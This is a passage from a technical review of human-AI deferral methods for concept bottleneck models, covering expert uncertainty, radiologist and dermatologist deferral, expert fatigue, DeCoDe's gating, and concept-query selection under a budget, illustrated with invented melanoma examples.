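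Average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to an expert's usefulness. Suppose that a dermatologist and a model are each right about irregular vessels on 85% of lesions. If both fail on the same blurred photographs, deferring those to her corrects none of the model's errors. If she fails on lesions with faint vessels and the model fails on lesions partly covered by hair, deferring the hair-covered lesions to her removes most of the model's errors. Two experts with the same average accuracy can call for very different deferrals, and telling them apart requires their answers to individual cases.

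### Doubtful answers

People often know when they are unsure. A dermatologist might say that irregular vessels are "probably present", or put the chance at 70%. An ordinary intervention cannot express that uncertainty, because it sets the concept to 0 or 1.

In the invented melanoma score from earlier, treating a dermatologist's uncertain answer as certain can change the diagnosis. A dotted lesion scores 0 without irregular vessels and 3 with them. Suppose the dermatologist is 70% sure the vessels are present. If the model records them as present, the probability of melanoma is 95%, above the 90% threshold for a diagnosis. If it enters 0.7 instead, the score is 2.1 and the probability is 89%, just below the threshold.

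Both figures are wrong. If the dermatologist's 70% is well calibrated, the probability of melanoma is 82%. This is the average of 95%, the probability with irregular vessels, and 50%, the probability without them, weighted by 70% and 30%. Entering 0.7 gives a higher figure because the logistic function is curved, so its value at the average score is higher here than the average of its values. If the predictor was trained only on zeros and ones, 0.7 is also unlike any input in its training data. Averaging the predictions avoids both problems, but the number of predictions to average doubles with each uncertain concept.

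In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), Collins and colleagues collected graded concept labels for bird photographs from people and examined how existing models handled uncertain interventions. They reported that training on uncertain concept labels may help a model handle such interventions.

Pugnana and colleagues follow Collins and colleagues in turning annotators' uncertainty into random answers. In the simplest form, an expert who is 70% sure that a concept is present answers "present" 70% of the time and "absent" 30% of the time. A Deferring CBM trained on such answers can learn that she is unreliable on certain photographs and defer those to her less often. But when it does defer, the label classifier receives her answer as a plain 0 or 1, so an unsure answer carries the same weight as a confident one.

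When a real expert is unsure, her answers also differ from random draws. She would probably give the same answer if shown the same lesion twice, and a poor photograph may lead her to misread several concepts at once. Drawing the answer for each concept independently would not reproduce such clusters of mistakes.

### Real radiologists

Few datasets contain both real experts' answers and the correct answers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) uses one that does, Collab-CXR, a public collection of 324 chest X-rays. Up to ten radiologists had read each image, with and without advice from an AI system, and estimated the probability of each pathology on a long list. The experiments used the 14 pathologies that the AI system covered.

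Their method trains only a router and leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. For each pathology in each image, the router accepts the model's answer, defers to a radiologist who has not seen that answer, or defers to a radiologist who has. The third option is useful because seeing the model's answer helped the radiologists on some cases but not others.

The system defers final labels, not concepts. The radiologist's answer about an enlarged heart is the output for that pathology, and no later step combines it with other findings. A CBM could instead use an enlarged heart as a concept for predicting a diagnosis, but these results do not show whether a radiologist's answer would improve that prediction.

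On average, the three routes were almost equally accurate. The model alone was right 92.0% of the time, unaided radiologists 91.9%, and advised radiologists 92.3%. The best router reached 97.5% accuracy over 20 random splits of the data while sending 38% of decisions to radiologists. A router without the advised route reached 92.0%, the same as the model alone.

This gain is surprisingly large given how little information the router needed. One of the versions that reached 97.5% received only the name of the pathology, so it had to use the same route for every X-ray when predicting a given pathology. Accuracy must differ greatly between routes on some of the 14 pathologies for such a fixed assignment to add more than five points. Either the advised radiologists were much more accurate than both alternatives on some pathologies and much less accurate on others, or the router with two routes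 failed to learn differences that it could have used. Sun and colleagues suggest that the router with two routes overfitted the small dataset, though choosing between two routes for 14 pathologies gives a router little capacity to overfit. Researchers should replicate the result before a hospital relies on it.

The "expert" also combined multiple radiologists. They had read different images, so training a router for each radiologist would have left very little data per router. Sun and colleagues therefore pooled the readings into one opinion per image and pathology. This preserved the effect of the advice but averaged away the habits of individual readers, which learning to defer is supposed to exploit.

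They repeated the experiments on two larger X-ray datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. They used real unaided readings but had to simulate the model's answers and the advised readings. The three-route router reached 98.8% on CheXpert and 96.9% on VinDr-CXR, compared with 95.0% and 95.3% for the two-route router. These results show that the method can work under the chosen error patterns, but not how advice affects real readers.

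Sun and colleagues' claim to be the first to evaluate learning to defer on real medical images with human annotations is too broad. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) also tested deferral on chest X-rays with expert annotations in *Too Much of the Same*, using a set-up from *Who Should Predict?* (2023) and a 2025 paper by Palomba and colleagues. CoDoC, a system published by Dvijotham and colleagues in 2023, used recorded opinions from breast cancer screening to learn when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to rely on clinicians. Sun and colleagues' work is probably newer in using real readings, made with and without advice, to choose among three routes. CoDoC and the earlier X-ray experiments also deferred final decisions, not concepts.

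### When the expert's accuracy changes

All these systems learn the expert's accuracy from past answers and then treat it as fixed. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the model is right about irregular vessels 70% of the time, the dermatologist is right 85% of the time, and λ is 0.1. Deferring is then the right choice. If her accuracy falls to 75% by late afternoon, deferring has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, against 0.30 for the model's own prediction, but a model that still uses the 85% estimate will keep deferring to her.

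An expert's accuracy can change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly called healthy, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper also identifies nine CIFAR-10H annotators who passed the dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

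Their remedy lets the deferral decision depend on time as well as on the input. One version learns a separate deferral output for each position in a sequence of cases, such as the first case of the day or the fortieth. The other is a recurrent network that carries forward a summary of earlier cases and also receives the expert's most recent known result, right or wrong. During training, the network receives the result of every answer. In use, it can receive a result only for a case it deferred, and only after someone has established the truth.

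In the main experiment, Mou and colleagues simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real CIFAR-10H annotators over sequences of 50 images. The two new versions of learning to defer gained most with the annotator whose accuracy fell sharply after about the thirtieth image. System accuracy was 90.4% with ordinary learning to defer, and 93.8% and 93.7% with the new versions. For the other two annotators, the gains were about two points and one point. The new versions deferred more images while the expert was accurate and fewer after her accuracy fell.

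Most of the gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern. The recurrent network lost at most 0.36 points when it received no information about her recent results. This feedback helped more when her accuracy dropped in a way not seen in training, but it still added only 0.58 points for a drop of 15 percentage points. The method is therefore better at predicting a familiar decline than at detecting a new one. If the model has stopped deferring to a tired expert, it also cannot detect that she has recovered.

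The simulated experts' accuracy depended only on the time, so Mou and colleagues also replayed each annotator's 200 real answers in their original order. The recurrent version gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over ordinary learning to defer, close to the simulated results, although the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. This is the best evidence in the paper that the method transfers to real people, but they were labelling small pictures of cats and lorries.

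For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues simulated the radiologist. They took the shape of the decline in accuracy from a study of tired trainee radiologists, rescaled it to the accuracy of radiologists on CheXpert, and amplified it so that differences between methods would show. They measured performance by the chance that the system scores a random image with a given finding above a random image without it. Averaged over 14 findings, this chance was 0.84 with their method and 0.79 with ordinary learning to defer. Ordinary learning to defer also had a separate model for each weekday, so the gain reflects changes within the day. Because they amplified the decline, the result is not an estimate of how much a hospital would gain.

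Mou and colleagues defer labels, but in principle their method would be straightforward to apply to concepts in a Deferring CBM, since each concept classifier could receive the time and the expert's recent results. Feedback on concepts would be harder to get than on labels. A biopsy can later establish whether a lesion was a melanoma, but it might be that nobody ever checks whether its vessels were irregular.

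The model's selection of cases can also change the expert's accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues trained three deferral methods to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed the condition. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the images with a collapsed lung. A radiologist receiving these cases would see the condition far more often than she was used to.

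To find out how such a skew affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants to classify 150 deferred galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth. Participants whose images came mostly from one class made more mistakes on that class than participants with a balanced set, whichever class it was. This differs from airport screening, where people may overlook weapons because they are rare. Exploratory analyses suggested that participants grew suspicious of a long run of identical answers and started to change correct ones. Radiologists might react differently, since they have more training and different expectations about how often a disease occurs.

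If the effect carries over to medicine, an expert's accuracy on a random sample of cases will differ from her accuracy on the cases the model selects. A Deferring CBM could produce the same kind of run, for example by deferring the irregular-vessels concept to her mainly in lesions that have them.

### What a hospital would have to record

Training compares the expert's answers with the truth, so a hospital would need both for every concept and every diagnosis. For 1,000 lesions with ten concepts each, the dermatologist who will later receive the questions would have to give 10,000 concept answers and 1,000 diagnoses, and the hospital would also need the true values. At the invented timings used earlier, ten seconds for a concept and five minutes for a diagnosis, the concepts would take her about 28 hours and the diagnoses about 83.

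The true values and the expert's answers must come from different sources. If a dermatologist's annotations serve as the truth, her recorded answers will always match it, and training will treat her as perfect. Instead, a panel of specialists could determine the concept values, and a biopsy could establish the diagnosis. Mistakes in the supposed truth teach the model wrong concept values and cause some of the expert's correct answers to be counted as errors. Even for ordinary CBMs, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that moderate noise in the training annotations reduces accuracy, interpretability and the benefit of interventions.

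Rare concepts need extra examples. If 3% of the 1,000 lesions have a certain vessel pattern, the hospital can check whether the dermatologist recognises it in only 30 cases. An estimate of 85% from 30 cases has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences that deferral depends on. The model also has to learn how her accuracy varies with the image, and it can learn very little about that from 30 cases.

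If the expert will see the model's prediction when she receives a question, she should also see it while the hospital collects her answers, because seeing it can change her accuracy. Each record should include her identity, since pooling experts' opinions hides individual weaknesses. It should also include the time and order of her answers so that the hospital can look for fatigue. A confidence rating takes little extra time and would let a later version of the model treat "probably present" differently from "present".

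A hospital could reduce the work by choosing in advance which concepts the model may defer to the dermatologist. The loss of a Deferring CBM is a sum over concepts, so the hospital can omit the deferral term for any concept that the model should always predict. It would still need the true values of those concepts, but not the dermatologist's answers. A pilot of perhaps 100 lesions could identify concepts on which she is clearly no better than the model, and she could then work only on the rest.

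## Deferring the label when the concepts do not settle it

When the concept set is incomplete, two classes can share the same concept values, and then even knowing every concept value correctly does not determine the label. For example, if no concept separates a deer from a cat, the label predictor must treat both animals alike. A person looking at the photograph can usually tell which animal it is, which is a good reason to defer the label.

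Call a complete set of concept values $c$ a profile. Let $P(c)$ be the share of cases with that profile and $P(y\mid c)$ the share of those cases that belong to class $y$. A predictor that knows only the true profile does best by choosing the most common class for each one, and its accuracy is then

$$\sum_c P(c)\,\max_y P(y\mid c).$$

With a complete concept set, this sum is 100%. Suppose instead that 200 of 1,000 lesions are dotted without irregular vessels, and that half of the 200 are melanomas. Any predictor limited to these concepts will misdiagnose about 100 of them. A dermatologist who is right on 90% of the 200 would misdiagnose 20. Under the margin rule, the model should defer this profile to her as long as the deferral penalty λ is below 0.4.

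Incomplete concepts reduce accuracy more on some datasets than on others. Koh and colleagues found that CBMs made about as many label errors as ordinary networks on knee X-rays and bird photographs.

### Deer and cats in CIFAR-10H

Pugnana and colleagues tested deferral with incomplete concepts on CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 images from ten classes. They added 16 concepts that earlier researchers had defined for each class, not for each image. Every deer therefore has the same 16 values, and these values do not distinguish deer from cats. Real people supplied the expert's labels. Nobody had annotated the concepts, so the researchers assumed a perfect expert for those. They trained on 70% of the images and tested on 20%. At λ = 0, the averages over three runs were:

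| System | What the expert could supply | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full Deferring CBM | Concepts and label | 98.4% |
| Deferring CBM without concept deferral | Label | 91.9% |
| Deferring CBM without label deferral | Concepts | 90.7% |
| Deferring black box | Label | 94.7% |

At λ = 0.5, the full model's accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as a standard CBM's. At λ = 0, label deferral alone raised accuracy 9.0 points above that figure, and concept deferral alone raised it 7.8 points. Using both raised it 15.5 points, nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the two kinds of deferral mostly corrected different errors.

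The results closely fit the explanation about deer and cats. If these two classes, about a fifth of the images, are the only ones that share a profile, a model with perfect concept values and no label deferral should get half of the deer and cats right and all the other images, or about 90% overall. The measured accuracy was 90.7%. The full model predicted 81.6% of the labels itself, close to the roughly 80% of images that show neither animal. If all those predictions were correct, the annotators were right on about 91% of the images they received.

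The comparison with the black box is uneven because only the Deferring CBM could consult a perfect expert on concepts. The concepts depend only on the class, so perfect answers nearly reveal the class. An annotator who mistakes a frog for a bird would probably also give the concept answers for a bird, but the simulated concept expert never makes that mistake. The 3.7-point lead therefore shows what perfect concept answers add, and it is weak evidence that a real person would help a Deferring CBM more than a black box. A fairer test would have derived each annotator's concept answers from the class that the annotator chose.

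At λ = 0.5, the black box was 87.8% accurate, about five points above the Deferring CBM. The black box could use anything in the image, including features that distinguish a cat from a deer, while the Deferring CBM could use only the 16 concepts. Relying only on these concepts also makes label deferral wasteful, because the model sends clear photographs of cats to the expert along with blurred ones.

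### What a deferred label means

The Deferring CBM defers a label based only on the concept profile, so a deferred label is evidence that the expert tends to be more accurate than the model, by more than λ, across cases with that profile. It does not mean that this particular image is difficult or that the expert will label it correctly, and it does not identify what she can see that the concepts leave out.

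Repeated deferrals of one profile can still help identify a missing concept. If most deferred labels in CIFAR-10H share the profile of deer and cats, a developer can look at those images and add a concept such as "hooves". In a clinic, dermatologists who see a cluster of deferred lesions with the same profile could ask which feature they use to tell those lesions apart. This works best for common profiles. With 112 yes-or-no concepts there are about $5\times10^{33}$ possible profiles, and the decision to defer on a profile that never occurred in training depends on how the network generalises from other profiles.

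A model may have reason to defer a label even when its concept list is complete. Pugnana and colleagues argue that the model can be right to defer the species for the two bird photographs in which the expert misjudged hidden parts, because correcting the concepts would not be enough to settle it. These photographs lack information, so a longer list of concepts might not help. The label classifier cannot distinguish this case from a shared profile.

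A linear label classifier would make it possible to trace how each concept affects deferral. It would have one score for each diagnosis and one for ⊥, the deferral output. Each concept that is present would add a fixed weight to every score, and the highest score would win. With invented weights:

| | Melanoma | Not melanoma | ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Added if dotted | 1 | −1 | 1 |
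| Added if vessels are irregular | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |

A lesion with neither feature scores −1 for melanoma, 1 for "not melanoma" and 0 for deferring (⊥), so the model predicts "not melanoma". A dotted lesion without irregular vessels scores 0, 0 and 1, so the model defers, because the dots add 1 to the score for ⊥ and subtract 1 from the score for "not melanoma". If the lesion also has irregular vessels, the scores are 3, −2 and 1.5, and the model predicts melanoma.

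A concept's effect on deferral depends on its weights for the diagnoses as well as its weight for ⊥. Irregular vessels add 0.5 to the score for ⊥ and 3 to the score for melanoma, so they lower deferral by 2.5 points relative to melanoma even though their weight for ⊥ is positive. An explanation should therefore compare ⊥ with the label that the model would otherwise have chosen.

Such a classifier is easier to read but can represent fewer rules. For example, it cannot represent a rule that gives the same diagnosis whenever exactly one of two concepts is present and defers when both or neither are present. Pugnana and colleagues used a three-layer network for the label, so its weights do not have this simple interpretation. In the published abstract, they state that their model can explain why it defers the final task. The preprint supports this with a few annotated bird photographs and leaves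 logic rules linking concepts to label deferrals for future work.

### How DeCoDe chooses between the model and the expert

He, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *DeCoDe*, let the label depend on more than the named concepts. They start from a decoupled CBM, an existing design that adds an unnamed representation $u$ to the named concepts $c$. The model computes one set of label scores from each and adds them:

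$$\text{label scores}=f(c)+\tilde f(u).$$

Suppose the named concepts give "cat" and "deer" equal scores. If the unnamed representation adds 1.5 to the score for "cat", the probability of "cat" rises from 50% to 82%. To keep the model's predictions dependent on the named concepts, training also penalises the difference between the prediction from $f(c)$ alone and the full prediction, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. This penalty discourages large adjustments by the unnamed representation, including useful ones such as the increase for "cat".

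After training this model, He and colleagues freeze it and add a small network called a gate. The gate takes only the named concepts as input and assigns a probability to each of three modes: model alone, model with human, and human alone. The system uses the most probable mode. A collaboration network then produces the label from the model's scores, the expert's label or both, with zeros in place of any input the mode excludes.

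Combining two opinions can be better than choosing one. Suppose the model gives "cat" a 55% probability and "deer" 45%, and a person who is right 70% of the time on either animal answers "deer". If their errors are independent, the probability of a deer rises to 66%. If the model had instead been 90% sure of a cat, the same answer would have lowered the probability of a cat only to 79%. The collaboration network can learn to weigh opinions this way if it sees enough examples.

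He and colleagues limit the use of the expert by adding a cost to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\big(r_{\text{model with human}}+r_{\text{human alone}}\big),$$

where $r$ is the gate's probability for a mode. If the gate gives the three modes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the cost is 0.5λ. Both modes that involve the expert cost the same, although one of them also uses the model's scores. An ideal collaboration network could ignore those scores whenever they were unhelpful, so "human alone" offers no advantage in accuracy or cost over "model with human". It might still be easier to learn from limited data, and it makes clear to a user that the model's opinion played no part.

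### Which mode the gate learns to choose

No dataset records which mode is best for each image, so He and colleagues construct training targets from who was right:

| Model | Expert | Target mode |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | Model alone |
| Wrong | Right | Human alone |
| Wrong | Wrong | Model with human |

The last row is odd because the rule assigns "model with human" only when both were wrong, although that option is meant for cases in which the two complement each other. Combining two wrong answers can sometimes give the right label, for example if the model ranked it a close second. But if the model and a dermatologist both classify a melanoma as benign, combining their answers is unlikely to help.

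The rule also selects the model alone more often than minimising the zero-one loss would. If the gate learns these targets perfectly, its probability for "model alone" equals the model's accuracy on the profile, and the other two modes share the rest. The gate can therefore involve the expert only where the model is right less than half the time. On a profile where the model is right 60% of the time and the expert 91%, the gate would still choose the model alone, even though deferring would remove most of the errors. For a two-class diagnosis such as melanoma or not, a reasonable model is seldom below 50% on any profile, so the gate would hardly ever involve the expert, and the cost term makes it do so even less.

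He and colleagues also describe soft targets, which divide the probability among the modes according to each mode's penalty. With penalties of 0 for the model alone and 1 for each other mode, the targets would be about 58%, 21% and 21%. Training also includes a separate term for the accuracy of the final label, which could train the gate to combine opinions where that helps. However, selecting the most probable mode passes no gradient back to the gate unless training uses a smooth approximation. The reported results range from using no expert input to using it on every image. The hard targets alone could not produce that range, so the experiments probably relied on soft targets or a movable threshold.

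### Results with simulated label noise

He and colleagues tested DeCoDe on three image datasets. None of them records human decisions, so they simulated an expert by corrupting between 10% and 50% of the true labels. The accuracies below are those of the decoupled CBM without an expert:

| Dataset | Content | Concepts | Classes | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Birds | 112 | 200 | 96.9% | 80.9% |
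| Derm7pt | Skin lesions | 8 | 2 | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| CelebA | Faces | 6 | 256 | 90.7% | 35.3% |

CelebA is an extreme case of incomplete concepts. Six yes-or-no concepts allow at most 64 profiles, so a predictor using only their true values could output at most 64 of the 256 classes. If the classes were equally common, its accuracy could not exceed 25%. The decoupled CBM did better than that, either because some classes are more common or because the unnamed representation helped. Wrong concept values also contribute to the low label accuracy. If errors on the six concepts were independent, all six would be right for only about 56% of faces.

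He and colleagues compared DeCoDe with three earlier methods of learning to defer, all built on the same decoupled CBM, so differences in accuracy came from how each method used the expert. DeCoDe was generally the most accurate for a given share of images sent to the expert. The exception they discuss is CUB with 10% noise, where one of the other methods was slightly more accurate when the expert saw few images. On CelebA, DeCoDe kept improving as the expert saw more images, while the other methods levelled off or declined. The best evidence that combining the model's prediction with the expert's label helps comes from a version of DeCoDe without the "model with human" mode. This version did reasonably well when it used the expert little, but lost accuracy when the expert's labels were very noisy.

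The simulated noise probably exaggerates this benefit. Suppose that on CUB the model is right 80% of the time, the expert is right 50% of the time, and each picks a wrong species at random when mistaken. When they agree, they are right more than 99% of the time, because two random errors among 200 species almost never coincide. Real people and image models tend to confuse the same similar species, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Like the earlier constant-accuracy experts, this simulated expert cannot show whether the gate learns where a particular person fails.

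### Can a user understand the gate's choice?

He et al. call DeCoDe's choice of mode interpretable because the gate takes only named concepts as input. These inputs can be listed and changed one at a time. But the gate's training targets depend on whether the model's full prediction was right, and that prediction also uses the unnamed representation. The gate may learn that the model does badly on a certain concept profile, but it has no information about whether the unnamed features settle a particular case. Two cat images with the same profile go to the same mode, even if the unnamed features identify one cat clearly and leave the other in doubt.

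A user also cannot fully explain the label from the named concepts. Correcting "irregular vessels" changes $f(c)$ but leaves $\tilde f(u)$ unchanged, so the unnamed features may outweigh the correction. The penalty on the difference between the two predictions limits this effect on average, but the effect may still be large for a single lesion. The decoupled CBM gains accuracy where concepts are incomplete by giving up the property that lets a user trace a label deferral in the Deferring CBM to a list of named values.

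Leakage can also affect the gate's named inputs. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that nothing in an ordinary CBM keeps other information about the input out of a predicted concept value. A score of 0.6 for "dotted" might partly reflect a blurred image, so the gate could defer because of the blur while appearing to respond to the dots. The paper's remedy, the Minimal CBM, trains each concept's representation to be predictable from the true concept value alone, which removes unrelated information. Using it with a gate like DeCoDe's would make the named inputs more trustworthy but would not reveal the unnamed features behind the label.

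He et al. interpret the CelebA results as a sign that DeCoDe defers because it detects that the concepts are insufficient. The training targets cannot establish this, because they mark the model's errors in the same way whether the cause was a missing concept, a wrong concept value or poor use of correct values. A more direct test would add the missing concepts and check whether the gate then defers to the expert less often on the affected classes.

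They also compared the concept gate with one that took the image as input, on CUB with a simulated expert who was 70% accurate. The image gate did slightly better when the expert saw few birds, but the concept gate was more accurate and more stable when she saw many. In principle the image contains all the information in its predicted concepts, so the concept gate probably had the advantage because it was easier to train on fewer than 5,000 images. The result suggests that restricting a gate to named concepts need not reduce accuracy much, at least on a dataset with as many as 112 concepts.

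To show how the gate uses concepts, He and colleagues averaged the concept values of the images in each mode, weighted by the gate's probabilities. They found that the model handled birds with distinctive, confidently predicted concepts, while the modes with a human relied more on visually obvious ones. These averages partly reflect which species went to each mode, and do not show that a particular concept caused the choice. Changing one concept at a time and checking whether the mode changes would be more convincing. Their intervention examples change concepts in this way, but show the effect only on the predicted label.

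## Choosing which concept to ask about

A Deferring CBM defers every concept on which the expert outperforms the classifier by more than λ, even when the expert's answer cannot affect the diagnosis. In the conceptual safeguards of Joren and colleagues, a model that has abstained instead selects the concept whose true value would be most informative about the diagnosis.

### From uncertain concepts to an uncertain label

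The concept encoder gives a probability $q_k$ that concept $k$ is present, but the independently trained task predictor $f$ accepts only zeros and ones. The safeguard therefore runs $f$ on every combination of concept values and averages the results, weighting each combination by its probability:

$$f(q)=\sum_{c\in\{0,1\}^m} f(c)\prod_{k=1}^{m} q_k^{\,c_k}(1-q_k)^{1-c_k}.$$

Joren and colleagues call this uncertainty propagation. A threshold τ then turns the averaged probability into a decision:

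$$\hat y=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } f(q)<\tau\\ \bot & \text{if } \tau\le f(q)\le 1-\tau\\ 1 & \text{if } f(q)>1-\tau\end{cases}$$

Here ⊥ stands for abstention, and τ = 0.1 means that the model needs more than 90% confidence to make a diagnosis.

Suppose the encoder gives a lesion a 70% chance of irregular vessels and a 30% chance of dots, and the task predictor has these invented values:

| Irregular vessels | Dotted | Chance of this combination | Melanoma probability |
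|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Present | Absent | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Absent | Present | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Present | Present | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the last two columns in each row and adding the products gives 0.549, so the model abstains at any threshold above about 55%. Rounding the concepts to "vessels, no dots" would have ignored the uncertainty in both and given 0.60.

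The sum assumes that the concept set is complete and that the concepts are independent given the image. The skin-lesion data break the second assumption, because Joren and colleagues split seven categorical annotations into 17 yes-or-no concepts. For example, a pigment network can't be both typical and atypical, but if the encoder gives "typical" a 50% chance and "atypical" a 40% chance, the sum puts a weight of 20% on lesions with both.

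With 17 concepts the sum has 131,072 terms, which is manageable when $f$ is a logistic regression. The sum has too many terms to compute for the 112 bird concepts, so Joren and colleagues suggest averaging over a random sample of combinations.

### The gain from one answer

When the model abstains, it ranks the concepts by how much an answer would change the label's probability. The measure is

$$\text{Gain}(q,k)=q_k(1-q_k)\,\big(f(q[q_k\leftarrow 1])-f(q[q_k\leftarrow 0])\big)^2,$$

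where $q[q_k\leftarrow 1]$ is the list of concept probabilities with the $k$-th set to 1. The factor $q_k(1-q_k)$ is largest when the encoder is at 50%. The squared difference is large when the label depends heavily on the concept. Their product is the variance of the label's probability after the answer, as the model foresees it before asking.

If the dermatologist confirms irregular vessels, the probability of melanoma in the example becomes 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.705. If she rules them out, it becomes 0.185. The gain is 0.21 × 0.52², or about 0.057. For dots, the two probabilities are 0.815 and 0.435, and the gain is 0.21 × 0.38², or about 0.030. Picking the most uncertain concept would result in a tie, since 70% and 30% are equally far from 50%. Asking about the vessels has the larger gain because the diagnosis depends on them more.

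The formula does not contain τ, so a high gain does not always mean a good chance of ending the abstention. If the model needs 70% confidence, asking about the vessels always settles the case, but asking about the dots settles it only when they are present, which is 30% of the time. At 80%, each question has a 30% chance of settling it. At 90%, neither question is enough alone. Asking both settles only 42% of such cases, because a lesion with just one of the two features stays at 50% or 60%, and someone still has to diagnose it without the model.

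### Spending a budget

A clinic usually has many uncertain lesions waiting and limited time for them. Joren and colleagues give each concept a cost $\gamma_k$ and set a total budget $B$ for a whole batch of abstentions. A greedy algorithm then builds the list of questions:

1. Compute the gain for every concept of every lesion in the batch.
2. Add the question with the highest remaining gain to the list and subtract its cost from $B$.
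3. Repeat until the budget runs out or no questions remain.

The dermatologist can work through the finished list whenever she has time, but her first answer cannot change the second question. If she finds no irregular vessels, the question about dots stays on the list, even though dots may no longer matter for that lesion.

The costs determine when the list ends, but not its order. If judging vessels takes a minute and spotting dots takes ten seconds, the algorithm still puts the vessels first, although the dots offer about three times as much gain per second. Dividing each gain by its cost would be a simple change, and would suit Joren and colleagues' suggestion that non-experts could confirm easy concepts, such as a red wing, and leave the harder judgements to specialists.

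### Coverage on skin lesions

Joren and colleagues tested the method on two tasks from Derm7pt, a set of annotated skin-lesion images. One was to detect melanoma and the other to detect either melanoma or basal cell carcinoma. The dataset's own annotations supplied the answers, so the expert was simulated and never wrong. The safeguard made a diagnosis on the following shares of lesions:

| Task | Confidence required | No confirmation | 10% budget | 20% budget | 50% budget |
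|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 95% | 4.3% | 38.6% | 52.9% | 70.0% |
| Melanoma | 90% | 14.3% | 38.6% | 72.9% | 82.9% |
| Melanoma | 85% | 14.3% | 100% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Melanoma | 80% | 34.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Skin cancer | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Skin cancer | 90% | 36.6% | 37.8% | 39.0% | 51.2% |
| Skin cancer | 85% | 36.6% | 37.8% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Skin cancer | 80% | 36.6% | 93.9% | 85.4% | 100% |

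Confirmation made a large difference on melanoma, but on skin cancer at 90% it made little difference until the budget reached half. The number of questions behind each column is unclear, because Joren and colleagues describe the budget as controlling the number of examples to confirm, while their algorithm applies it to individual concepts.

The paper shows accuracy only as curves, and reports that the safeguard had higher accuracy and coverage than an ordinary CBM. Every percentage for melanoma corresponds to a whole number of lesions out of 70, which suggests a test set of that size. The rise from 14.3% to 72.9% would then be a rise from 10 lesions to 51. An accuracy of 90% on 51 lesions has a margin of error of about eight points, so these data could hardly verify the guarantee that calibration gives at the 90% threshold.

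They also balanced the data so that half the lesions were cancers. If melanoma made up 5% of a clinic's lesions and looked the same as in the dataset, a predicted probability of 90% would correspond to a true probability of about 32%. A clinic would have to recalibrate the model before relying on its threshold.

In two rows of the table, coverage falls as the budget grows. A correct answer can make a diagnosis less certain, although Joren and colleagues write that confirmation will in principle always improve coverage. In the worked example with a 70% threshold, confirming the vessels raises the probability to 70.5% and the model diagnoses melanoma. If the next answer is "no dots", the probability drops to 60% and the model abstains again. Withdrawing the diagnosis is appropriate in this case, because the earlier confidence came partly from the chance that dots were present.

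An ordinary CBM with randomly chosen confirmations covered 8.6% of the melanoma cases at the 90% threshold and a 20% budget, against 72.9% for the safeguard. The safeguard both propagates uncertainty and chooses which questions to ask, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Joren and colleagues separate them for recognising flycatchers in the bird data, at a 95% threshold and the same budget. Coverage was 46.2% for the ordinary CBM with random questions, 63.5% after adding propagation, and 84.6% after also choosing questions by gain. On that task, choosing the questions raised coverage slightly more than propagation did.

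A clinic might not need concept questions for less demanding uses. At 80% confidence, a neural network without concepts covered 86.6% of the skin-cancer cases without help, about as many as the safeguard did with a 20% budget. However, the network never reached 80% confidence on melanoma.

### Asking several equally good models

A single encoder can be confidently wrong. If it assigns a 2% probability to irregular vessels that are plainly visible in a lesion, $q(1-q)$ is about 0.02 and the question about vessels ranks very low. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty by comparing several CBMs that are about equally accurate but rely on different concepts.

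The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is within a small tolerance of a good reference model's. It is far too large to compute for neural networks, so Feng and colleagues train a small, varied selection from it, called a Rashomon slice. The ten members in their experiments share one frozen image network, and each adds its own concept predictor, label classifier and small trainable modules. Training lowers the loss of the worst member, which keeps them all accurate, and penalises similarity between their concept predictions. On animal photographs, training the slice took 2.8 GiB of memory, compared with 37.1 GiB for ten separate full networks.

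If the members disagree too much about a label, the system abstains and asks an expert about one concept. It then gives more weight to the members that agree with her answer, and continues until the weighted vote is clear enough or the budget is used up. Suppose six members predict melanoma and four do not, and the dermatologist reports irregular vessels. Five of the six and one of the four had predicted them. If each member that had not now counts for a quarter, the vote for melanoma rises from 60% to 75%. (The quarter is invented for illustration.)

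In a conceptual safeguard, an answer about vessels replaces one input to $f$ and leaves the other concept probabilities unchanged. In the slice, it also changes how much the system relies on each model, so it can change the estimates for pigment and dots. This makes better use of a correct answer, but a wrong one probably does more damage, because the system then relies more on the models that make the same mistake as the expert.

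Feng and colleagues compared the slice with a single-model safeguard and with ten models trained from different random starting points. They tested on dermatofibroma, a benign growth that is one class in the skin-lesion image set HAM10000. Across the thresholds and budgets they tried, the slice made more diagnoses with fewer questions, and those diagnoses were more accurate. HAM10000 has no concept annotations, so an automatic pipeline supplied the concepts. The simulated answers presumably came from the same pipeline, so the result is weak evidence of how the slice would perform with a dermatologist's answers.

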